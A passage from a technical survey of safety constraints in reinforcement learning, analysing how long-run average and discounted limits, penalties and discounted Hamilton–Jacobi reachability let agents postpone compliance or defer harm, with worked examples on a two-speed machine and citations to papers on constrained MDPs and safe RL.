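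The exact timing may matter less for carbon than for the machine. Berg and Sørensen (2025), in *The National Carbon Price and Welfare on Alternative Paths Towards Net Zero*, find that under a carbon budget, following Hotelling's rule or cutting emissions in a straight line loses very little total welfare compared with the best path. Delaying the machine's Fast steps by ten steps loses about two-thirds of what the allowance is worth. One difference is that each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, which favours spreading the cuts over many years. The machine's Fast steps all bring the same extra reward, so the agent has no reason to spread them out. Berg and Sørensen find a much larger loss when the target only requires net-zero emissions by a certain date, with a far higher welfare cost per tonne than under a budget.

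## A limit on long-run average harm: why compliance can be postponed forever

Some harms, unlike a catastrophe, can happen repeatedly, such as a factory exceeding its emissions permit for an hour or a delivery robot blocking a pavement. Over an endless run, even rare violations can add up to infinite harm, so designers who don't want to discount harm may cap its average per step instead of its total.

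A long-run average gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. If an agent commits a violation at each of the first $T$ steps and none afterwards, its average over $N$ steps is $T/N$, which falls to zero as $N$ grows, whether $T$ is ten or ten million. Discounted reward, however, depends almost entirely on the early steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 50 steps carry 99.5% of the total weight. The limit therefore does not constrain the agent during the steps that determine nearly all of its reward.

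### A machine that commits violations instead of breaking

Suppose the two-speed machine can no longer break. Each Fast step now counts as a violation, with a safety cost of 1, and Slow steps have no cost. The rewards are still 1 for Fast and 0.5 for Slow, and the discount factor is still 0.9. In the long run, at most 1% of steps may be violations.

An agent that runs Fast for $T$ steps and Slow forever after earns

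$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}0.9^t+0.5\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}0.9^t \;=\; 10-5\,(0.9^T).$$

The plan earns 8.26 for $T=10$ and 9.97 for $T=50$. It satisfies the limit for every $T$ because its long-run average harm is always zero. Adding another Fast step always raises the reward, so there is no best $T$. The rewards approach 10, but only an agent that runs Fast at every step earns exactly 10, and every step is then a violation, so the problem has no optimal policy.

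The best stationary policy runs Fast with probability 0.01 at each step and earns 5.05, about half of what a policy can earn by postponing compliance in a way that meets the limit but defeats its purpose.

Tightening the limit does not change the highest value the agent can approach, because the plans above would qualify even if the long-run share of violations had to be zero. The Lagrange multiplier is therefore zero. For any multiplier $\lambda$, the agent can bring its score as close as it likes to $10+0.01\lambda$ by postponing the switch to Slow, and this value is smallest at $\lambda=0$. With a multiplier of zero, the agent has no reason ever to run Slow. Under a lifetime risk limit, the penalty for a violation rises with time, but here a violation at any single step carries no penalty.

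An average limit does not cap the risk of any finite stretch, so permitted plans can approach a forbidden one. In the machine example, the plans get closer to always running Fast as $T$ grows. A lifetime limit avoids this problem because it caps the risk of every finite stretch.

### Why no finite record settles the average

The running average may never settle. Suppose the agent alternates between Fast and Slow phases, each 99 times as long as everything before it. Violations then make up at most 1% of all steps so far at the end of each Slow phase, and at least 99% at the end of each Fast phase. A limit on only the lowest levels the average keeps returning to would permit this behaviour, so a careful definition limits the highest levels instead.

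Researchers also use the long-run average's insensitivity to early behavior to construct strategies. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) builds a strategy from a series of phases, making phase $i$ so long that all the earlier phases together have at most $2^{-i}$ times its length. The earlier phases then have almost no effect on the running average.

A long trial can mislead an inspector just as badly. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives an example with two states. Whatever the agent does, it leaves the starting state with a small probability $p$ per step and returns with an even smaller probability $p'$. One policy earns 1 per step in the starting state and nothing in the other, and a rival does the reverse. With $p=0.001$ and $p'=0.0001$, the first policy has the higher expected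 total for about 1,700 steps, but its long-run average is 0.09 against the rival's 0.91. For any length of trial, some choice of probabilities makes the policy that is worse in the long run look better throughout. If each unit of reward stands for a step without a violation, a policy may do well in the trial and still break a limit on the long-run average of violations.

### Adding an average to a discounted sum

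In their survey of mixed criteria, Feinberg and Shwartz trace objectives of this kind to 1982, when Golabi, Kulkarni and Way used a mixture of average and discounted reward to manage a state's road surfaces. Systematic study began in the 1990s. Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, combined a discounted sum and a long-run average of the same reward. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises

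$$w\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\;+\;(1-w)\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the discounted sum on the same per-step scale as the average. Using a multiplier to turn an average safety limit into a penalty gives an objective of the same form, except that the average is of the safety cost and is subtracted.

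Krass and colleagues found that randomised stationary policies can outperform non-random ones, that policies which change with time can do better still, and that an optimal policy might not exist. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and at any step it can give up that step's reward to earn 2 per step forever after. With a discount factor of 0.3, the discounted sum is highest if the agent never upgrades, but the average is highest if it upgrades at some point. Each step of delay raises the discounted sum and leaves the average unchanged, so the agent always does better by upgrading later, as long as it eventually upgrades.

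If the discount factor is above 0.5, the conflict in this example disappears, because upgrading at once is best for both parts. More generally, *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation* (Liu and Filar, 1995) states that in a finite problem, for every discount factor above some threshold below 1, a single stationary policy is optimal for the discounted sum, the average and any mixture of them.

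Patience does not have this effect on the machine, because its reward and its safety cost are different signals. Fast earns more than Slow at every step, whatever the discount factor. A more patient agent must exceed the rate the limit is meant to enforce for longer to get the same share of the available reward. To come within 0.1% of the highest value, an agent must run Fast for 59 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and for 619 steps with a factor of 0.99.

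Although the best policy may be missing, good ones have a simple form. Liu and Filar describe a procedure that finds a policy within any chosen tolerance of the highest value:

1. Choose a step $N$ so late that the discounted reward still to come is smaller than the tolerance.
2. From that step on, use a policy with the highest long-run average.
3. Work backwards from step $N$ to the start, choosing at each step and in each state the action with the best combined score.

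The last stage accounts for how an early action affects the later average. If the action has no effect on that average, the agent follows the best discounted policy until some step, then switches to the best average policy.

Others extended this result beyond finite problems. Fernandez-Gaucherand, Ghosh and Marcus (1993), in *Controlled Markov Processes on the Infinite Planning Horizon*, allowed general sets of states and actions and combined an average cost with several discounted ones. Feinberg and Shwartz report that, for any tolerance, some near-optimal policy matches the average-optimal policy after a certain step. Ghosh and Marcus then studied systems that move continuously under random disturbances, where an agent can also come as close as it likes to the optimum by following the best discounted policy until a fixed time and the best average policy afterwards. Filar and Liu (2001)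 proved that in most cases near-optimal policies of this kind exist even when the agent does not know the transition probabilities precisely.

### When the agent can return to compliance

Switching late doesn't lower the long-run average if the best achievable average is the same from every state. Liu and Filar show that the agent can then come arbitrarily close to the highest discounted value and the highest average at once. The condition holds, for example, if the agent can get from any state to any other. For a safety limit, the agent must be able to return to acceptable behaviour from any state its early violations may lead to.

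Even if an agent needs a million steps to clean up a spill, and the spill does harm throughout, the long-run average harm is still zero. The cleanup may also have little effect on the discounted reward if it starts late enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving up ten steps of Slow reward from step 50 on reduces the discounted reward by 0.017.

The limit does restrain early behaviour when some of its effects are permanent. Suppose running Fast is harmless in itself but has a 1% chance of opening a leak that nobody can repair. Once it leaks, the machine causes one unit of harm at every step, at either speed. The long-run average harm is 1 if the machine ever leaks and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability that it ever leaks. A 1% limit on average harm therefore limits that probability to 1%.

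The agent may now take one Fast step, and it does so immediately. If the machine doesn't leak, the agent runs Slow forever. If it does leak, running Fast can do no further harm, so the agent runs Fast from then on. This plan earns $1+0.9\,(0.99\times5+0.01\times10)\approx5.55$. An optimal policy exists again, and the agent can no longer get close to 10.

Most real systems probably lie between these examples. An agent that exceeds a noise limit can fall silent later with no lasting effect, but one that drains a wetland may not be able to restore it. An average limit therefore protects the wetland but doesn't restrict how long the agent can keep making noise before it complies.

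### Chichilnisky's criterion for future generations

Economists have met the same problem in trying to treat present and future generations fairly. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) considers criteria for ranking endless streams of utilities, with one utility between 0 and 1 for each generation. She calls a criterion a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it prefers one stream to another, changing the utilities of generations after some date can't alter the ranking. A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if its ranking doesn't depend on the utilities of any finite number of generations.

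Chichilnisky requires a criterion to be neither a dictatorship of the present, like a discounted sum, nor a dictatorship of the future, like a long-run average. It must also rank a stream higher whenever one generation becomes better off and none becomes worse off. A discounted sum plus a long-run term meets these requirements, and she proves that, under certain regularity assumptions, every criterion that meets them has this form.

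The sum responds to both the present and the far future, but it can still leave a planner with no best plan. Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, examine a version for consumption paths $c(t)$ that settle down over time:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\delta\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,u(c(t))\,dt\;+\;\alpha\lim_{t\to\infty}u(c(t)),\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

Here $u$ turns consumption into utility, $\delta$ is the discount rate and $\alpha$ is the weight on the infinite future. They apply the criterion to the Ramsey model, a standard growth model in which society splits its output between consumption and adding to a productive stock. Under discounting alone, the best path approaches a stock at which one more unit would add output at the rate $\delta$. A larger stock would support higher consumption forever, so a plan that ends at or below that stock can be improved by saving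 more in the distant future. A plan that ends above it can also be improved, by following the discounted path for longer before the extra saving begins, so no plan is optimal.

Asheim and Ekeland instead ask what happens if each generation makes its own choice and anticipates the choices of later ones. When the initial stock is small, the generations follow the discounted path. The weight on the infinite future has no effect, so it doesn't lead them to build up the stock. When the stock is large, that weight may lead them to conserve more of it than they would under discounting alone.

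As with the leaking machine, permanent effects give the long run more influence. Chichilnisky finds the sharpest differences between her criterion and discounting in problems with irreversible decisions. An exhaustible resource is an exception when people value only what they consume of it. She cites Geoffrey Heal's result that the long-run term then changes nothing, because the highest consumption such a resource can sustain forever is zero. If people also value the remaining stock, the best plan leaves some of it unused.

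### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also postpone a task forever when it gains nothing from the delay. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent whose only goal is that someone press a button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems safe. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

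The machine's agent, unlike the button-pressing agent, gains reward from every delay. It can see that a plan with no switch to Slow breaks the limit, whereas the button-pressing agent is mistaken about what its later self will do. Both failures are possible because the requirement has no deadline. Someone may still press the button however long it has gone unpressed, and the machine's long-run average may still be zero however many violations it has committed.

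Fallenstein and Soares trace the mistake to the agent's trust in its later selves. Their agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory, that an action is at least as good as a default. To rely on a later self that uses the same theory, it needs an axiom that whatever the theory proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind with such an axiom is inconsistent, so the agent can prove that waiting is fine even though no later self will press the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once, but it also can't justify harmless changes to its own code.

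The paradox also arises with probabilities instead of formal proofs, as the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. In the post, each agent in an endless sequence must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. The oracle can, without contradiction, put that probability at 1 for every agent, even though no agent ever presses the button.

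One remedy, from Fallenstein and Soares, is to give the agent a numbered series of theories and let it trust only the theory below the one it is using. An agent that starts with theory 7 can justify only seven changes to itself, so it can't pass the task on forever, but it also can't make an eighth change, however useful. A commenter on the post makes the more general point that the button gets pressed whenever the chain of successors must end.

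Another remedy is to discount the goal, so that sufficiently late events make almost no difference. The agent can then compare plans to any desired accuracy by looking at a finite stretch of time. Fallenstein and Soares show that agents with such goals can trust an unlimited series of successors. However, discounting changes the goal. In the discussion of the post, one participant asks whether a wonderful civilisation that died out after some finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Another doubts that infinite decision problems deserve much attention, since so many methods of reasoning fail on them.

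Something similar can happen in ordinary planning. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that never moves because, at every tick, waiting one more tick scores slightly better than committing to either of two nearly equal routes.

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* suggests a remedy that doesn't require a deadline. If the agent assumes that a task it doesn't do now will never get done, then doing the task becomes critical. For the two-speed machine, the agent would choose today's probability of running Fast as though it would use that probability forever. This restores compliance, but it also returns the agent to the stationary policy worth 5.05.

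### Deadlines, windows and slower discounting

A limit on the machine works better if it constrains what the agent does within a finite time. The simplest change is a deadline after which the agent may commit no violations. If the deadline is step 50, the best plan is to run Fast until then, which earns 9.97. An optimal policy now exists, but the agent commits 50 violations in a row, and the designer can't choose a deadline without deciding how much early harm to accept.

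A limit on each block of time also controls the rate, but longer blocks give the agent more freedom to do harm early. If the agent may commit one violation in every block of 100 steps, it runs Fast on the first step of each block and earns 5.50. If it may commit ten in every block of 1,000 steps, the rate is the same, but the agent commits all ten at the start and earns 8.26.

| Requirement | Best plan | Discounted reward | Violations in the first 1,000 steps |
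|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average of at most 1% | None exists | Approaches 10 | Any number |
| Same limit, stationary policies only | Fast with probability 0.01 | 5.05 | 10 on average |
| No violations from step 50 on | Fast for 50 steps, then Slow | 9.97 | 50 |
| At most 1 in each block of 100 | One Fast step at the start of each block | 5.50 | 10 |
| At most 10 in each block of 1,000 | Ten Fast steps at the start of each block | 8.26 | 10 |

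With fixed blocks, an agent could commit ten violations at the end of one block and ten more at the start of the next. A sliding window prevents this by applying the limit to every run of 1,000 consecutive steps. But the agent then has to remember when each recent violation occurred to know when its allowance will recover. There are more than $10^{23}$ possible records of these times, whereas fixed blocks require only the agent's position in the block and a count of violations, which gives about 11,000 combinations.

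Random harm can make a limit on either kind of window impossible to satisfy with certainty. Suppose a machine commits a violation with probability 0.5% at every step, whatever the agent does. Its long-run average is half the permitted 1%, yet slightly more than 1% of 1,000-step blocks contain more than the ten violations allowed. In an endless run, some block is certain to exceed the limit under any policy. The designer can instead limit the expected number of violations per block, but must then accept that some blocks will exceed that limit.

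Feinberg and Shwartz favour replacing the average with a discounted sum whose factor is close to 1. Their theorem in *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* guarantees that an optimal policy then exists. For the machine, a safety discount factor of 0.999 and a cap of 10 on the discounted sum of violations correspond to a violation rate of 1%. The agent runs Fast for ten steps, with a small chance of an eleventh, and then runs Slow forever, earning 8.26. If the factor moves closer to 1 while the rate stays at 1%, the agent postpones compliance for longer. At 0.9999, it runs Fast for 100 steps.

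A discount factor of 0.999 also reduces the weight of a violation at step 10,000 to about 1/22,000. This is harmless for this machine because the agent prefers to commit its violations early. But an agent that could delay harm and still collect the reward would have a reason to do so.

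## Discounted safety limits: how harm can move into the far future

Discounting the safety cost ensures that a finite problem has an optimal policy, but it also lets an agent meet the limit by delaying harm. Take the machine whose Fast steps cause violations, with a safety discount factor of 0.999 and a cap of 10 on the discounted sum, which corresponds to a violation rate of 1%. Suppose each violation is a spill of waste, and the agent can seal the waste in drums that leak $D$ steps later. If it runs Fast at every step, the discounted sum of violations is

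$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.999^{\,t+D}=1000\,(0.999^{D}),$$

which falls within the cap once $D$ reaches 4,603. From then on a drum leaks at every step, a hundred times the intended rate, and the agent gives up no reward at all.

### What discounting safety gains

Designers accept this risk because discounting makes the problem much easier to solve. If reward and safety use the same discount factor, some stationary policy is optimal, so the agent doesn't need to track the time or how much of its safety allowance it has used.

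Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, start from the requirement that an agent stay inside a safe set with high probability. They replace it with a discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe at each step, because that sum has the same form as a discounted reward and standard learning methods can estimate how it changes with the policy. They prove that if the class of policies is rich enough, the best value of the constrained problem is arbitrarily close to the value found by adding the constraint to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. An algorithm can therefore adjust the policy and the multiplier together.

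Discounting also fixes a problem with learning the probability of staying safe forever. Let $V$ be that probability for a safe state that always leads back to itself. Without discounting, the usual update sets $V$ equal to $V$, so an initial guess never changes, even if it is zero. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* instead uses the discounted update $V=(1-\gamma_c)+\gamma_c V$. Its only solution is 1, so repeated updates move a wrong guess toward 1.

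### The chance of a catastrophe before a random stop

As with reward, a discount factor on safety can stand for a random stop, here with probability $1-\gamma_c$ after each step. If a catastrophe costs 1 and happens at step $\tau$, with $\tau=\infty$ if it never does, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t c_t\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(\tau=t)\,\gamma_c^{t}=\Pr(\text{the catastrophe comes before the stop}).$$

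With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent could plan to destroy the machine at step 29 and still meet a 5% limit, because $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. With a factor of 0.99, it would have to wait until step 299.

A discounted limit does restrict the true risk over a finite period. Any catastrophe up to step $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma_c^T$, so if the discounted risk is at most $d$, then

$$\Pr(\tau\le T)\;\le\; d\,/\,\gamma_c^{T}.$$

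Paternain and colleagues use the same idea to choose the limit. Keeping the discounted sum of violations below $\delta\gamma_c^T$ is enough to keep the probability of leaving the safe set by step $T$ below $\delta$. For a 5% risk and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.018 for 100 steps and about 0.000002 for 1,000.

Their guarantee ends at step $T$. On the two-speed machine, with a discount factor of 0.9, limiting the risk to 5% over 100 steps requires a cap of about 0.0000013. The agent can meet even this small cap by running Slow for 106 steps and Fast forever after, which makes the machine certain to break eventually.

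### The two-speed machine with both factors at 0.9

Return to the machine that can break, with a discount factor of 0.9 for both reward and safety and a cap of 0.05 on the discounted risk. If the agent runs Fast with probability $p$ at every step, the machine survives each step with probability $1-0.01p$. The discounted risk $C$ and discounted reward $R$ are

$$C=\frac{0.01\,p}{1-0.9\,(1-0.01p)},\qquad R=\frac{0.5+0.5\,p}{1-0.9\,(1-0.01p)}.$$

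Setting $C$ to 0.05 gives an optimal policy with $p\approx0.524$ and a reward of about 7.28, more than the 6.86 available under the lifetime limit. But the machine has a 0.52% chance of breaking at each step, so it lasts 191 steps on average and is certain to break eventually.

Other plans are just as good by this objective. Each unit of discounted risk requires 100 discounted Fast steps, and each Fast step earns 0.5 more than a Slow one. A breakdown also ends the run, which costs nine discounted steps of at least the Slow reward. For every possible plan, therefore,

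$$R=0.5\,(10-9C)+0.5\,(100C)=5+45.5\,C.$$

Reward depends on the discounted risk and nothing else, so every plan that uses the whole limit earns the same amount.

| Plan | Discounted risk | Discounted reward | Broken within 100 steps | Ever broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for 6 steps, Fast with probability 0.83 on the seventh, then Slow | 5% | 7.28 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Fast with probability 0.524 at every step | 5% | 7.28 | 41% | 100% |
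| Slow for 5 steps, Fast with probability 0.23 on the sixth, then Fast | 5% | 7.28 | 61% | 100% |

An agent that takes its risks early has a 6.6% lifetime risk of breaking the machine, the lowest possible for any plan with the full reward. But nothing in the objective favors this plan. An algorithm that searches only among stationary policies can't find it, and will return the policy that runs Fast with probability 0.524 forever.

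The Lagrange multiplier is exactly 45.5 here. At that value, Fast and Slow are equally good at every step, so the agent has no reason to take its risks at one time instead of another. Larger problems usually have fewer ties, because actions also affect which states come next. Still, any objective built from discounted sums gives two plans with the same sums the same value, no matter how much their lifetime risks differ.

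Checking the limit from every state, not just the start, removes some of these plans. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) call a state safe under a policy if the expected discounted cost from that state onwards is within the limit, and they require this for every starting state where it is achievable. They are concerned that a limit on the average over starting states can hide some very dangerous ones. In the machine example, their condition rules out running Slow for five steps and then Fast forever, because the discounted risk after the Slow steps is 8.5%. It doesn't rule out running Fast with probability 0.524 at every step. The discounted risk from a working machine is then always 5%, so the machine counts as safe until it breaks.

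### When reward is more patient than safety

The tie disappears when the two discount factors differ. If safety has the higher factor, the agent takes its risks early, as it does under a lifetime limit. If reward has the higher factor, the discounted harm per unit of discounted reward falls over time, so the agent delays its risks.

Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.9 for safety and rises to 0.95 for rewards. The weight of safety relative to reward then halves about every 13 steps. The three plans in the table still have a discounted risk of 5%, but their rewards are now 12.33 for taking the risks early, 13.86 for the constant probability and 15.06 for waiting. Waiting is the best plan of all, even though it makes a breakdown certain.

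The machine that commits violations instead of breaking shows the problem even more clearly. A steady violation rate $\kappa$ has a discounted sum of $\kappa/(1-\gamma_c)$, so a designer who wants a rate of at most 1% and uses a safety factor of 0.99 will set the limit at 1. The conversion is correct for an agent that spreads its violations evenly. But if the agent commits none before step $n$ and one at every step afterwards, the sum is

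$$\sum_{t=n}^{\infty}0.99^{t}=100\,(0.99^{n}),$$

which is at most 1 from $n=459$ on. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by waiting, since the first 459 steps don't affect its average. It earns 1 per step in the long run, the same as an agent with no limit. Spreading the violations evenly would earn 0.505.

This can also happen when reward is discounted. With a reward discount factor of 0.999, the best plan runs Slow until about step 459 and Fast after that. It earns about 816 of a possible 1,000, compared with 505 at a steady rate of 1%.

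Raising the safety discount factor $\gamma_c$ only delays the violations. For a target rate $\kappa$, the agent can violate the safety limit at every step after about the first $\ln\kappa/\ln\gamma_c$ steps and still meet the target. For a target of 1%, this point comes after 4,603 steps at a factor of 0.999 and 46,050 at 0.9999. At one decision per second, even the higher factor delays permanent violation by only about 13 hours.

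Giving safety the higher discount factor avoids this incentive, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that implementations often do so. But Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, tuned the safety factor for several existing algorithms on simulated robots and settled on 0.5 or 0.6, while their own method used a reward factor of 0.99. At 0.6, a fall ten steps away has 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one. This may do little harm in their tests, where a robot that loses its balance soon hits the ground, but it would be a poor choice for a system whose failures develop slowly.

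### Penalties and the delay before failure

Many designers skip the limit and subtract a penalty from the reward after a failure. Whether this works depends on how long a failure takes to happen. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is too close to stop, so no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that failure follows within $H$ steps.

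Suppose each step after a failure gives a reward of $-C$, forever, and that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that enters an irrecoverable state can collect the highest reward for at most $H$ steps before the penalties start, so it earns at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Safe actions are therefore always better if

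$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty per step has to exceed these amounts:

| Delay before failure | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.87 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| 100 steps | 37,648 | 1.73 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 steps | $5.7\times10^{45}$ | 23,163 | 1.72 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 0.1 is enough to deter a failure ten steps away, but a failure 1,000 steps away requires about 23,000. Applied as a single penalty at the moment of failure, that is 2.3 million times the largest reward. If a designer sets the penalty for a delay of ten steps, it will be too small to deter a failure 1,000 steps away.

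In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues use a delay of ten steps and recompute the penalty from the rewards seen so far. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and practises on ten-step sequences predicted by that model. On four simulated robots, it earned at least as much reward as earlier safe-learning algorithms, with a fraction of the violations. When they set the penalty by hand, higher values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

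The formula assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Thomas and colleagues also sketch a version for random outcomes. They call an action dangerous if it leads to failure with probability at least $p$ even when the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They assume that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. A finite penalty then requires $q\gamma^H>p$. They note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so this condition can't be met. The argument can still work if safe and dangerous actions are separated by a gap, with every dangerous action far riskier than $p$.

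Suppose safe actions carry at most a 1% risk of failure and dangerous ones at least 50%, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. If dangerous actions cause failure within ten steps, a penalty of 1.24 per step is enough. If failure takes 390 steps, the formula gives no answer, because a 50% chance of failure that far away has a discounted weight of 0.0099, while a 1% chance of failure today has a weight of 0.01. Raising the penalty doesn't help because it multiplies both weights by the same amount.

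In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a single penalty at the moment of failure, again with deterministic outcomes. They prove that if failure always occurs within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. These policies are also the best among those that never fail, and raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal. The penalty they derive grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's horizon.

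In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives over the edge, it gains 1 unit per unit of time while falling and then breaks. Driving from the edge to the far end takes 5 units of time. The robot discounts a reward $t$ units of time away by $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ measures how far ahead it looks. With $\tau=1$, the penalty for hitting the ground must be at least 4.4 to keep a robot at the edge from driving over it if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 295 if the fall takes 5, and about 44,000 if it takes 10.

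A longer horizon doesn't always reduce the required penalty. With a fall of 1 unit, the required penalty drops from 59 at $\tau=0.2$ to 4.2 at $\tau=1.5$, then climbs towards 6 as $\tau$ grows. A patient agent counts everything it loses by walking to the far end, so jumping becomes more attractive again.

Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. If the robot is penalised when it leaves the shelf and not when it lands, a penalty of about 2 is enough even for the longest fall. For the waste drums, this would mean penalising the agent when it fills a drum. The difficulty is identifying when failure becomes unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the failures but not the irrecoverable states, since finding those requires knowledge of how the system behaves.

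Two other papers address failures that occur after an uncertain delay. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) bases the penalty on a learned, discounted estimate of danger, but the guaranteed size of that signal still shrinks exponentially with the delay. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) proposes a reward that doesn't require a bound on the delay, though its guarantee applies under optimal conditions.

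A penalty is also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. On the machine with both factors at 0.9, an agent always runs Fast if the penalty for a breakdown is below 45.5 and never does if the penalty is above 45.5. At exactly 45.5 the agent is indifferent, so no penalty can hold it to a discounted risk of 5%. Massiani and colleagues show that this problem is general, and their results for a risk limit of zero don't extend to limits above zero.

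### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Control engineers often measure safety by how close a system comes to failure. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can stay safe, the value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. If the value is negative, a collision is unavoidable. For a system without randomness, where $x'$ is the state that follows action $a$, the value satisfies

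$$V(x)=\min\big\{g(x),\;\max_a V(x')\big\}.$$

This equation has no discounting, so it has the same defect as the undiscounted probability of staying safe. If a state has a margin of 1 and leads back to itself, any value up to 1 solves the equation, and repeated updates may never correct a wrong guess.

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, introduced discounting to obtain a unique solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then made the approach practical for learning agents, with the equation

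$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\big\{g(x),\;\max_a V(x')\big\}.$$

The equation can be interpreted as describing a run that ends now with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case only the current margin matters, and otherwise continues. The equation has one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact ones and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than traditional methods can handle.

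For a factor below 1, though, the solution can label a doomed state as safe. Suppose a car has a margin of 1 until it hits a wall and a margin of $-1$ from then on. If the crash is unavoidable and $n$ steps away, the discounted value is

$$V_n=1-2\gamma^{n}.$$

The sign of $V_n$ is wrong once $\gamma^n$ falls below one half. With a factor of 0.9, a crash seven steps away is classified as safe. With 0.99 the error starts at 69 steps, and with 0.999 at 693. As the factor approaches 1, $V_n$ approaches $-1$, the correct undiscounted value, for every fixed $n$. A larger negative margin for the crash would also make the error start at a greater number of steps, for the same reason that a larger penalty makes an agent avoid more distant failures.

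Researchers therefore often raise the discount factor during training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses a discounted equation of this kind and justifies it by the limit as the factor approaches 1. Emergency braking suits this approach because a car that can't avoid a collision will hit something soon. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discounting as ad hoc.

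In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) start from a value function by Choi and colleagues and avoid the wrong sign by multiplying each future margin by its discount weight before taking the most extreme result. The weights are positive, so the margins keep their signs. In the car example, the value becomes $-\gamma^n$, which is negative however far away the crash is. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that repeated updates still converge to a unique solution.

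The delay now affects the size of the value instead of its sign. With a factor of 0.9, a crash 100 steps away has a value of about $-0.00003$, while a car that can stay safe forever has a value of exactly zero. An exact calculation can separate the two, but a neural network with an error of 0.001 probably can't. The method is therefore more useful for proofs and accurate numerical solutions than for distant failures in large learned systems.

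*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the trade-off between stable learning and accurate values. In the equation of Fisac and colleagues, a single factor controls both, and accuracy requires a factor near 1 while stability requires one below 1. *λ-Reachability* instead uses a stretch of recorded behaviour whose length is random, because the stretch continues after each step with a fixed probability. The learning target is the worst margin observed in the stretch, together with the current estimate for the state at its end. For a stretch of $n$ steps, the algorithm includes that estimate with probability $\delta^n$.

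Updates converge for any $\delta$ below 1. As the continuation probability approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value, even with $\delta$ fixed. With a continuation probability of 0.99 and $\delta=0.95$, each update cuts the largest error to at most 16% of its previous size, compared with 99% for the discounted equation at a factor of 0.99. These updates don't by themselves make distant failures visible. In the car example, a crash 90 steps away still looks safe at those settings, which is only somewhat better than 69 steps. The advantage is that a designer can raise the continuation probability further without making the updates less stable.

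However, this method needs longer records. With a continuation probability of 0.99, it needs stretches averaging 100 steps, and in practice Chen and colleagues cut them off at a maximum length. They tested the method on simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid collisions, and found that it gave more accurate safety margins and boundaries than the discounted equation. Their method also measures how safe an existing policy is, which is easier than finding the safest one.

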